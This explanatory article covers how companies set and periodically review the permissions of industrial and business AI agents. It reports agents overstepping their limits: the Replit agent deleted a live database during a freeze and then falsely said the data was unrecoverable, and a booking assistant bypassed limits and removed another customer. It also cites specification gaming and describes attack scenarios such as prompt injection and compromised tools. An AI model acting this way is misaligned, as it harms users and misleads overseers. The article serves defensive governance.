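# Periodic review of AI systems in industry: how much latitude to allow and how often to check it

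## What does it mean to review an AI system's latitude?

An AI system's latitude is the set of actions it may take, tools it may use and data it may read without asking a person first. Somebody decides these permissions in advance. For example, a purchasing assistant may be allowed to read contracts and write to suppliers, and a factory model may be allowed to follow vibration readings and warn the maintenance crew about a failing bearing. In a review, people with the authority to change that latitude examine whether it is still right. A periodic review takes place on a schedule, while a triggered review follows an event, such as a new model version, a new tool or an incident. Reviews are the job of the deployer, the organisation that puts the AI system to use, which is often not the one that built it.

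Much of the present concern is about AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. In most agents, a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, chooses the steps. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes the parts of such a system. The LLM is combined with external tools, external data sources, a memory and a planning workflow. The designer adds goals, conditions that start the agent working, and rights to act on other systems.

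Splitting latitude into actions, tools and data is useful because one part can be far too wide while the others are fine. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the hypothetical example of a calendar bot whose actions are harmless but which can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. In another of their hypothetical examples, an agent that installs security patches has write access across the whole file system. When a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it does both, because the access that lets it install patches also lets it delete logs. The data part of latitude, called the data allowance, covers what a system may keep or learn from as well as what it may read.

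A permission is a much smaller unit, a single technical grant such as the right to read one database or change one pump setting. Security engineers usually call it a "privilege". The glossary entry *privilege* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the word as a right that gives an entity access to an otherwise restricted object, state or resource. The basic rule for granting permissions is least privilege, which means a system gets only the permissions its task needs. NIST's entry *least privilege* applies the rule to users "or processes acting on behalf of users", a wording from 2015 that fits today's AI agents.

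A list of a system's permissions is not enough to determine its latitude. Two agents may both be allowed to change a pump setting, but if only one needs an engineer's approval each time, the other has much more latitude. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also distinguish permissions from affordances, which are the resources and opportunities in a system's surroundings through which it could affect the world. For example, a network link to a pump controller is an affordance, and authorisation to send commands over it is a permission. They advise asking whether the task needs the affordance at all, then working through every action it could enable, and then using permissions to limit it. They are writing about loss of control over much more advanced AI, but the advice applies equally well to ordinary plant software, where a single configuration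 change could bring an unneeded link into use.

### Capability and permission

What an AI system can do is separate from what it is allowed to do, though discussions of autonomy often confuse the two. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil propose rating them separately. They compare AI systems to employees, who may be able to do a job alone and still need a signature first. They judge capability from observable behaviour, such as planning and tool use. They then set the allowed autonomy level, a step on a scale of independence, according to the possible impact of the system's actions, whether people can reverse them, and who answers for the outcome. Capability limits how much autonomy a system can be allowed, but greater capability does not by itself raise the allowed level.

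One of the paper's two cases is an assistant for oil-field engineers, who go through some 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. It can query databases, run equipment-sizing calculations and combine the results. The paper rates it as capable of carrying out multi-step tasks under supervision, but the company restricts it to advice because its conclusions can't be checked against an external ground truth, interpreting them takes engineering judgement, and a wrong sizing decision can't be corrected once the equipment is down the well. The other case, a system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, is allowed to act under supervision because staff can verify its output and reverse its repairs.

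On this view, a better model does not by itself justify more latitude. The data-repair system also shows why a reviewer should assess the whole system rather than its components. Each sub-agent can complete a task that a person has defined, but together they find a gap, diagnose the cause and start the repair, so Zheng and colleagues rate the combined system a step higher than any of its parts. Their evidence is limited because the company assessed its own systems, and the two cases illustrate the method without testing it. Showing that the tighter setting prevented harm would require a comparison with similar systems running at their full capability.

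### Monitoring, auditing and testing

Several other activities are easily mistaken for a review. One is continuous monitoring, the automatic checking of a running system against rules that people have already set. NIST also uses the term more broadly. It defines *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)* as maintaining ongoing awareness of security, vulnerabilities and threats, and explains in a note that "continuous" means often enough to support decisions about risk. So somebody must choose the frequency even of continuous monitoring.

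The patching agent shows a limit of monitoring. It had permission to delete the firewall logs, so software that compares actions with permissions would not have raised an alarm. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend monitors that flag departures from a baseline of normal behaviour, and one of those might have caught the deletion. But a person approved that baseline earlier, and the monitor cannot detect whether the approval was a mistake. Checking for such mistakes is the job of a review, which examines the rules themselves.

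A review still needs monitoring records, which may be poor. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), based on three workshops with practitioners and a literature review, reports repeated calls for more guidance on methods, including field studies and incident monitoring. A deployer who plans a review around logs should first check that the right ones have been kept.

NIST's entry *audit* defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. A company can audit itself or bring in outsiders. An audit may find that an agent's actual permissions match the approved list perfectly, even if the list is a bad one. NIST's definition of a *security audit* also includes judging whether controls are adequate and recommending changes, which covers a good part of what a review does. But a review also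 has to decide how much latitude to allow. Auditors have to be independent, whereas whoever makes that decision takes on responsibility for what the system does. Zheng and colleagues therefore hold that an agent should have no more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to answer for.

Testing before launch, like a review, helps determine how much latitude a system should have, but with less evidence. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, sets out a testing sequence for industrial sites. Operators begin on test equipment, move to more realistic systems outside production, and only then test in production. The results apply to one model with one set of tools and data, at one time. The Australian Cyber Security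 Centre and its partners warn that agents may also behave differently under evaluation. They consider reliable validation of agent security nearly impossible because current evaluation methods only partly reproduce real conditions. If they are right, a launch test can support little more than a cautious initial grant of latitude. A later review can draw on what the system did in real use.

### Where AI sits in a plant

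Operational technology (OT) consists of computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes, for example by opening a valve. It includes industrial control systems, building management and fire control. Information technology (IT) is ordinary business computing, such as office software that changes records. Engineers commonly use the Purdue model, which ranks systems by their distance from the physical process, to describe how OT and IT fit together. The table lists the model's levels, with examples of established and potential AI uses from the nine-agency guidance.

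| Purdue level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators that move equipment | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers that regulate a process or production line | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room systems and operator screens for one process or line | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
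| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and historians, which store plant measurements | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Agents and language models that improve workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data |

According to CISA and its partners, predictive machine-learning models, which use past measurements to forecast something specific such as a pump failure, are typical of levels 0 to 3. Language models are typical of the business levels, 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the plant has exported from its OT network. The agencies' examples of AI agents are also only at levels 4 and 5.

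This describes common practice, not a legal boundary, and the guidance is voluntary. The agencies advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT, because they can produce plausible falsehoods. They also advise operators to limit active control by any AI system unless a human is in the loop, meaning a person can step in before the action takes effect. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data outwards, so that the AI system has no standing connection into the control network.

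For a review, the level an AI system's actions reach matters more than the level where its software runs. An agent on a business server at level 4 that can write to a controller at level 1 is effectively part of the control system.

### A made-up example: the pumping plant

The following plant is fictional, and so are all its numbers. They exist to give later calculations something definite to work on.

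A pumping plant runs a maintenance agent that may read 5,000 sensor channels and ten years of maintenance records. The agent opens work orders on its own and proposes pump settings, which take effect only after an engineer approves each one. It takes 200 actions a week, about 3 of them in abnormal plant conditions. The plant's managers now want to let it change the settings itself.

The agent's latitude currently includes opening work orders and reading a great deal of data, but it has to ask before changing pump settings. Granting the plant's request would not change the agent's capability, since it already works out the settings. The agent would gain permission to write to the pump controllers and would no longer need the engineer's approval.

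A mistaken work order goes to a maintenance worker, who may notice that nothing is wrong with the pump, whereas a mistaken setting goes into a controller at level 1 and changes how a pump at level 0 runs. CISA and its partners describe a fictional AI system meant to predict the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. They list the risk that the owner replaces equipment too early, which is costly but slow and visible. They urge caution where AI influences control directly, because trouble can escalate before the operators know about it.

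Reviewers of the pumping-plant agent have to decide three things. One is how much latitude the agent should have. They can refuse the request or grant it in full. They can also allow changes only on certain pumps, only within a narrow range, or only while conditions are normal.

Another question is how much data the agent should have. This has to be decided separately, because taking away the agent's power to act doesn't reduce what it can read or what an intruder could extract from it. The agent may need all 5,000 channels and the full ten years of readings, or only a tenth of that. Whether it may learn from the readings is also a separate decision. CISA and its partners point out that measurements such as pressures and flow rates, which are normally short-lived, can persist in a model trained on them.

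Finally, the plant sets a date for the next review and lists the events that would bring it forward. The nine agencies recommend regular review sessions with vendors, governance boards and operators, but they do not name an interval, so the plant has to work one out itself.

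## Why does latitude that was right at launch stop being right?

A company approves an AI system's latitude for a particular model, with particular tools and data, and for the workplace and supervision in place at the time. Any of these can change while the approval stays on file. Some changes widen what the system may do, which is called scope creep, the gradual growth of permissions or tasks beyond what somebody approved. Other changes leave the permissions as they were but make them riskier to use, so an audit against the approved list would miss the added risk.

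### A new model or a new tool

Replacing the model is the easiest change to notice, and vendors now release new ones several times a year. The new model usually inherits the old one's permissions, including any that were harmless only because the old model never used them. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent that might disable security updates to avoid restarts because its goal is to maximise a system's uptime. This is specification gaming, where an agent reaches its goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. A weaker model with the same permission might never have found the shortcut, in launch tests or in use.

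A real AI assistant took a shortcut of this kind in 2026, when it booked gym classes further ahead than the booking system was meant to permit. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and which it could not reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), commenting on an ABC News report of the case, does not connect this behaviour with a change of model. But the case shows that access can allow actions that the person granting it has not thought of, and a more capable model is likely to find more of them.

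Companies often add tools and data sources one at a time, each for a good reason, but the combination can cause trouble. Suppose the pumping plant's maintenance agent gets an email tool so that it can ask suppliers about spare parts. It could already read ten years of maintenance records, and now it can also send them outside the company. Someone who looked only at the email tool could easily miss this. A new data source can also expose the agent to prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in text it reads.

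A tool can also change after its approval. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that some tools load new software packages while running, and that a tool may send instructions back to the language model. In one of their invented scenarios, a company connects an outside scheduling component to a customer-support agent without thoroughly checking its permissions, and the component gets broad access at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent still relies on authorisation decisions it stored earlier, so the attacker can use account functions that should need a new check for each request. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

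### A changed plant and new dependants

Drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs when the plant or its data changes but the model does not. A predictive model learns patterns from past measurements, and its forecasts are good only while new measurements follow those patterns. If the pumping plant replaces its worn pumps with a type that vibrates less, a failing new pump may vibrate no more than a healthy old one did. The agent, which learnt the signs of failure from the old pumps, could then propose normal settings for a pump that is about to break down.

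In an invented example, if 2% of the agent's 200 weekly actions were wrong at launch, it made about 4 mistakes a week. If the new pumps raise the error rate to 6%, it makes about 12 with the same permissions. An engineer who approves each pump setting may catch some of the extra mistakes. Without that approval, those mistakes would go straight to the controllers, so latitude that was acceptable at 4 mistakes a week may not be at 12. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend monitoring agents' outputs for drift but give no figure for how much is too much.

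Each mistake can also become more harmful while the agent's accuracy stays the same, because other systems have begun to rely on its output. At the pumping plant, a maintenance worker may still catch a mistaken work order. If the purchasing department later connects its ordering software to the work orders, the software will order a new pump because of the same mistake. The maintenance agent has gained no new permissions, and its owners may not know about the connection, since another department made it.

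The agencies describe a similar problem between agents. An attacker who compromises one agent can affect another that fully trusts it. A language model's false output can also pass down a chain of agents that accept it as true. A reviewer therefore has to find out who uses a system's output, because the system's list of permissions does not show this.

A new model or tool can trigger a review if somebody reports it, but drift and growing reliance often don't, because no single day's change looks important. This is a large part of the reason to schedule reviews.

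### The procurement agent whose permissions nobody checked again

ASD's ACSC and its partners combine several of these causes in a hypothetical scenario. A company deploys an AI agent to handle purchasing approvals and vendor communications. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates these permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust its actions.

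An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's permissions. The attacker can now change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few rights gets a trusted program with many rights to act for them. The logs show a trusted agent at work, which delays discovery.

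The agencies list their recommended practices separately from the scenario. The table matches the two, and adds what each check might miss.

| Step in the scenario | Later check that could have caught it | What the check might miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent holds broad access to finance, email and contracts | Compare each permission with what the task needs, and withdraw the rest | Excess access inside a permission that the task does need |
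| Other agents begin to trust its output | Compare the register of approved agents with those actually running, and examine the logs of messages between agents | Staff or ordinary software that also rely on the output |
| An attacker compromises a minor tool | Verify again every tool and version on the approved list | An attack that begins after the latest check |
| The attacker changes contracts and approves payments | Require a person's approval for high-impact actions | A false request that looks routine to the approver |
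| The logs look legitimate | Compare the agent's logs with independent monitoring records | Payments that look normal in both sets of records |

The first check would probably have helped most. If the agent had only been able to read contracts and draft payments, the attacker could have done only those things, whichever tool they used to get in. Auditing changes in permissions, as the agencies advise, would have found little at the time of the attack, because the attacker used permissions the agent already had.

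The access in this scenario was too broad from the start, so it only partly illustrates how latitude that was right at launch can stop being right. Because access was checked only at launch, there was no limit on the mistake's exposure time, which is how long a wrong permission stays in place before somebody finds and corrects it. Meanwhile, other agents came to rely on the system more, which increased the damage the mistake could do. The scenario is invented, so it shows how such an attack could work but is not evidence of how often one happens.

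### People supervise less closely, or differently

An agent also gains latitude when it no longer has to ask for approval, and users can sometimes remove that requirement themselves by changing one setting. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives figures on how users do this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of its own product.

Anthropic used two kinds of records, from late 2025 and early 2026. Records from Claude Code, its agent for writing software, let it follow whole working sessions. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent that a customer had built on Claude, but could not reliably join these into sessions. Claude judged how complex each task was and whether a person was involved. Anthropic checked these judgements against internal data where it could, but for privacy reasons its staff could not read the underlying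 records.

At the time, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had it approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. These figures compare people with different amounts of experience, so they do not mean that auto-approval doubled over months.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn is about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, which Anthropic suggests may be because the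 user base doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

The longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. Anthropic infers from this that better models were not the only cause. If that is right, a company that reviews its agents only when the model changes could miss a considerable loosening of supervision between releases.

One possible explanation for these figures is that people come to trust the system carelessly after a few hundred sessions without a problem, so they stop reading the requests and then turn them off. The sampled tool calls offer some support for this, since people were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and only 67% on highly complex ones. However, Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

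Anthropic favours the other reading, that experienced users supervise better by letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. The higher rate of interruptions fits this, since people who had stopped watching would presumably interrupt less. A later company experiment also suggests that turning off approvals may remove less protection than it seems to. The 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were asked to approve, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026).

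The data do not show which of the two readings is right, partly because an interruption is weak evidence of careful supervision. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August to 3.3 in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The company counts that as a good sign too. Both interpretations may be right, but then the number of interventions alone does not show whether supervision is good.

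Anthropic lists rival explanations. Experienced users may take on harder work, which needs more human input, and the default setting pushes new users towards approving each step. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions got through under each style of supervision, ideally with users randomly assigned to each.

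Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells agents that are more useful when they run unattended. It uses these findings to argue against rules that require people to approve every action. That argument may hold for software, which programmers can test before release. It applies less easily to the pumping plant, where a wrong setting affects a real pump. Anthropic itself says the shift may be slower or take another form where output is harder to verify.

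Supervision can also change because a vendor changes a default. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that new sessions on three of its plans would no longer ask for approval of each action. Instead, a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, would block the unsafe ones. Anthropic reports that the classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the paid testers, so the change may well have made many users safer. But if a company had approved Claude Code on the understanding that it asks first, that was no longer true of new sessions on those plans unless the company had fixed the setting in place. Help Net Security reports that auto mode remained optional on the enterprise plan at first, to give administrators time to evaluate it.

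### Two agents with more access than they needed

In July 2025 an AI agent from Replit, whose service builds software from instructions in ordinary language, deleted a customer's live database. The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr says the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles after nine days of work on the app.

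A copy of the data or some made-up records would have been enough for the agent to develop the app. But Replit used one database for both development and live operation, so every permission the agent had for development also applied to the real records. SaaStr says it had never imagined that development and live operation shared a database. heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* notes that the app was a demonstration, though the deleted data was real. The same access would have mattered much less when the project began and the database held little of value.

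Lemkin had also declared a freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to make no changes, but the agent still had permission to write to the database. A reviewer who read only the instructions would have thought the agent had far less latitude than it did. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, which was false, and he restored it himself. Because the agent had made this false claim, its own account of why it acted is weak evidence.

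Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better ways to restore data, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's current documentation describes separate databases, so that work in the editor does not directly change live data. This separation removes the agent's excess access, which another instruction would have left in place.

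The other incident is in dispute. In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had an interruption in a service that shows customers their spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not required the usual approval from a second person.

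Amazon says that user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls", caused the interruption, not AI, and that the same could have happened with any developer tool or with manual changes. It describes the event as very limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and says no customer contacted it about the interruption. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper also reported an earlier disruption involving another of Amazon's AI tools, but Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

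The two sides disagree about whether to blame the agent, but both describe access that was too broad. Amazon's explanation strengthens the case for reviewing permissions, because an agent that inherits its user's access also inherits every mistake in it. A review of such an agent therefore has to include its users' permissions. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which makes sense on either account.

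Neither account explains how the engineer got those permissions. They may have been too broad from the first day or grown over time, so the incident is good evidence of excess access but weaker evidence of scope creep.

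## How should a company decide how much latitude an AI system gets?

A company can decide this one action at a time. For the maintenance agent at the fictional pumping plant, a single verdict would be too strict for the work orders or too loose for the pump settings. The procedure has four steps:

1. List every action that the system's permissions make possible.
2. Rate each action by how severe the harm could be, whether people can reverse it, how long they have to intervene, and how likely the system is to get it wrong.
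3. Give each action its own autonomy level.
4. Check whether actions that are acceptable singly become dangerous in combination.

This is a synthesis of voluntary official advice and published proposals, not a legal requirement.

### Listing and rating the actions

The list should start from the system's permissions, because a job description leaves out actions that nobody intended. No description of the patching agent's job would have mentioned deleting firewall logs, but its permissions allowed that. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for assessing business agents, proposes a register that records, for each tool, the types of action, the limits on the values an agent may enter, the approvals needed and how to undo the result.

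Limits on the values an agent can set matter because one permission can allow very different actions. Permission to write to a pump controller, for example, may allow both a 1% change of speed and a full stop. A company can treat these as separate actions only if something outside the agent enforces the boundary, such as a controller that rejects values outside a set range. The Replit deletion showed that an instruction to the agent is not enough.

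ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Companies should rate the time available to intervene separately, because people may be too late to undo an action that is reversible in principle. CISA and its partners warn that trouble can escalate before operators notice it.

Severity should mean the worst plausible result, because almost any action usually causes no harm. Reversibility should refer to effects in the world. An engineer can restore an old pump setting in seconds but cannot restore a worn seal. Zheng and colleagues similarly count a coding agent's changes to a source-control repository, which keeps earlier versions, as reversible, but not an agent's control commands to an industrial chemical process. The time to intervene depends on staffing as well as on how fast the physical process changes, so the same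 action may deserve a worse rating at night, when fewer staff are on duty.

Actions with the same error rate can have very different ratings. Suppose, for illustration, that the pumping-plant agent opens 100 work orders and proposes 40 pump settings a week, and that 2% of each are wrong. If each wrong work order wastes an hour of labour, they would waste about 100 hours a year. There would also be about 42 wrong settings a year. If nobody checked them and one in a hundred damaged a pump, the plant would have a pump damaged about every two and a half years.

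It is safer to let severity, reversibility and time to intervene set the highest level an action can have than to average all four ratings into one score. In an average, a low error rate could cancel out a severe and irreversible harm. The likelihood of error can then lower that level but not raise it, because likelihood is the hardest of the four to estimate, especially for rare situations. Only about 3 of the agent's 200 weekly actions take place in abnormal plant conditions, so after a month the plant would have only about a dozen examples.

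### The Allowed Autonomy Level scale

The company then turns the ratings into an autonomy level. Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil define five Allowed Autonomy Levels, A1 to A5, each nicknamed for the role people still play.

| Level | What people do | What the agent may do | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Carry out the task, calling the agent when they need it | One limited task per call, never on its own initiative | An error in a single call, which the caller corrects |
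| A2, "instructions on" | Give instructions, make the decisions and act on them | Analyse and recommend | Bad advice, which may lead to a bad decision |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervise | Carry out a task of several steps, with safeguards | An unwanted action, though supervision and reversal limit the harm |
| A4, "mind on" | Set goals and fixed limits, and handle exceptions | Carry out open-ended work without approval of each step, including irreversible actions | Usually a flaw in the goals or limits |
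| A5, "mind off" | Set policies | Make and carry out decisions within those policies | A breakdown of governance or accountability |

For many companies, the change from A2 to A3 matters most, because the agent's mistakes become actions. At A3, a person approves the action, people can reverse it, or the company has some other way of limiting the harm. From A4 upwards, nobody supervises the individual steps, so safety depends on how well people wrote the goals and limits beforehand. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3, and want much stronger justification for anything higher.

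A3 is rather broad for judging latitude. It includes both an agent that waits for approval every time and one that acts alone because people can undo the result. The agent that acts alone has far more latitude, so a company that uses the scale should record which safeguard applies as well as the level.

Zheng and colleagues rate capability on a parallel scale, C1 to C5, which caps the autonomy level at the same number, so a C1 system can go no higher than A1. A pattern-recognition model that returns results only when somebody calls it is at C1, and a system that advises on predictive maintenance is at C2. A C3 system can plan, use tools and complete tasks that people define. A C4 system can work out the tasks itself from a goal, and a C5 system could run an entire operation.

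To use the two scales together, a company first rates the system's capability. It then considers the possible impact, reversibility, accountability and safeguards, and looks for a level at or below the ceiling where the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company should redesign the application before deploying it.

The scale includes no test for what counts as acceptable. ExxonMobil uses its existing risk questionnaires to decide this, and other companies need their own. Two companies could therefore follow the method correctly and still put the same system at different levels.

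Keeping permission separate from capability makes later changes simpler. Zheng and colleagues note that their drilling-data system, now at A3, could run at A2, where it would only recommend repairs. The company can move the system between the two levels as repairs become easier to undo or conditions change, without rating its capability again.

They normally give a whole system one level, though they would let individual workflows of the oil-field assistant advance to A3 if those workflows are limited and reversible. Giving every action its own level extends that idea. It takes more work, but a company doesn't have to restrict an agent's harmless actions just because the agent can also do something dangerous.

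### How CAGE-1 differs

Sure's framework has five readiness levels, from 0 to 4. A Level 0 agent stays in an isolated test environment. At Level 1 it can find and summarise approved information, and at Level 2 it can prepare actions for a person to approve. A Level 3 agent carries out limited actions within set boundaries. At Level 4 it carries out approved workflows under continuous monitoring and keeps enough evidence for someone to reconstruct its decisions.

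Levels 1 to 3 correspond roughly to A2 and A3, but Level 4 is very different from A4. An agent needs more controls and better evidence to reach Level 4, whereas an agent at A4 no longer has step-by-step supervision. A manager who assumed that a Level 4 agent was ready for A4 could remove the supervision that had made the agent safe.

Sure is also more specific about what approval should mean. In one scenario, a finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment to a known supplier, but company policy requires an extra approval above $50,000. The software holds the payment until it is approved and records the reason for the hold. The same distinction between preparing an action and carrying it out is useful on ExxonMobil's scale. If an action needs approval, the software should block it until approval is given.

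Like Zheng and colleagues, Sure reports no test of whether the levels reduce harm. ExxonMobil has used its scale on two working systems, but its developers leave for future work the question of how much assessors differ in the levels they assign. Sure's cases and their before-and-after scores are illustrative. Sure proposes trying the framework on three to five agents with deliberate faults, such as outdated data and missing approvals. For now, both scales are best treated as vocabularies for recording a decision and the reasons for it.

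### Permissions that are dangerous together

Rating actions one by one can miss dangers that arise when agents interact. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege has this weakness because it considers only what one identity can access directly. An agent with no access to a sensitive file may still have authority to approve someone else's access, or may influence agents that hold permissions it lacks. Parisel proposes "least autonomy", which also limits what agents could bring about through one another.

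The formal version treats a company as a tree. The whole organisation is at the top, with divisions and departments below it, and individual resources such as reports and message queues at the ends. Parisel defines the distance between two different resources as

distance = F / 2^(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Two resources in the same department are closer together than two that have only the company in common. Each extra level of depth divides the distance by four, and F can at most double it, so sensitivity never outweighs a level of the hierarchy.

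Two agents "meet" if one can write to a place the other reads, or if they can message each other directly. When they meet through a shared resource, the writing agent's influence on the reading agent is the largest distance between anything the writer can write and anything the reader can read. If the influence reaches a threshold the company chose, an arrow runs from the writer to the reader. An agent's effective autonomy is its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can reach along the arrows.

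Least autonomy then has three conditions. No agent's effective autonomy may span more than a specified distance, the company must have authorised every arrow, and the arrows must not create certain risky combinations, such as one that lets an agent influence its own approver.

One of Parisel's invented examples has two agents, here called the requester and the decider. The requester writes a market-risk report and puts evidence in a review queue. The decider reads that queue and writes release decisions, which unlock an item for the requester to read. The decider can also read a deployment policy that belongs to engineering.

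The market-risk report belongs to finance. Finance and engineering are both in the operations division, at depth 1, and F is 1.75, so the distance between the report and the policy is 1.75 / 8, or 0.21875. This equals the example's threshold, so there is an arrow from the requester to the decider.

Each agent passes on its own, since neither spans more than 0.21875 and the limit is 0.5, but the pair fails because the requester can influence the agent that approves its request. The requester could put false evidence in the queue and get the item released without having permission to release anything.

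The example also shows a weakness in the method. Suppose the company stops the decider from reading the engineering policy, which has nothing to do with the manipulation. The largest remaining distance, between two finance resources, is 1.75 / 32, or about 0.055, which is below the threshold. The arrow and the warning therefore both disappear, although the requester can still supply false evidence to its own approver. A reviewer should therefore check for agents that can influence their own approver, whatever the distance.

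Parisel acknowledges other limits. The model is static, so it leaves out the order of actions and any conditions on approvals. The distance between two actions on the same resource is zero, even if one reads a record and the other deletes it. The labels do not cover physical safety. The method has not yet been evaluated. A flagged combination warrants a closer look but does not prove that an attack would work.

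A small company can do a simpler check by hand. For each pair of agents, it asks what one can write that the other reads, and whether either approves the other's actions. Ten agents make 90 pairs, counting each direction separately, which is tedious but feasible. If the company finds a problem, the usual remedy is to split the agents' roles. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend creating separate roles with clear boundaries, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", and prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges.

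### The official advice, and what caution costs

Government agencies are more cautious than either scale requires. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. For repetitive work, they suggest also considering other solutions, including dropping low-value processes. Until security practices and standards mature, they put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

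A literal reading of this rules out most uses of A4 and A5. But the same agencies also recommend increasing an agent's independence in stages, and they describe controls for high-stakes actions, which would need the agreement of several agents as well as a person's approval. They evidently expect some organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks. For any task, they want the people who design or operate the system, never the agent, to decide when approval is needed. Their examples of actions where mistakes are serious enough to require a person's approval include resetting systems and deleting critical records.

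CISA and its partners advise plants to limit how much AI actively controls a process without a human in the loop, partly for safety and partly because AI may respond too slowly. If a system only makes recommendations, operators can put them through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If the system changes control logic itself, the agencies want safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state to mark points where people can intervene. The plant also needs a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation when the AI's output is no longer good enough.

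Too little latitude also has drawbacks, including delay. Sure compares two versions of an agent that wants to restart a faulty component in a company's live computer systems. The first restarts it immediately. The second first checks its authority, the possible damage and whether changes are permitted at that time, and gets approval if the impact is high. Sure calls the first "faster but riskier" and the second "slightly slower". This is weak evidence because the scenario is invented and gives no times or losses.

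The plant can make its own estimate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the agent's 40 weekly proposals waits half an hour for an engineer, who then spends three minutes on it. The pumps run on outdated settings for 20 pump-hours a week, and the engineer spends 2 hours on approvals. How much the delay wastes depends on how much better the new settings are, which the plant can measure.

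Requiring approval for everything may also reduce safety, because people may stop paying attention and check the few actions that matter poorly. Approval can fail badly, as when Anthropic's paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further human error, and frequent trivial approval requests could plausibly do the same.

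The safety argument for more latitude is weaker in emergencies than it might seem. If a pump must stop within seconds, a conventional protective device can usually stop it, and the agencies advise owners to consider established technology before more complex AI. If there are hours to spare, an engineer can approve the change. More latitude is therefore most useful for frequent, small adjustments that people can reverse. Human involvement also keeps operators in practice in case the AI fails, a benefit that a calculation of delays would leave out.

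The evidence so far favors caution for high-impact actions. The Replit deletion was a real loss that followed from excess access, while Sure's slower restart is hypothetical. This evidence does not justify the same caution for actions with small, reversible effects.

### What the pumping plant should allow

The table applies the procedure to the plant. The ratings are invented, and a real plant would need its own engineers to make them.

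| Action | Worst plausible harm | Can people reverse it? | Time to intervene | Likelihood of error | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
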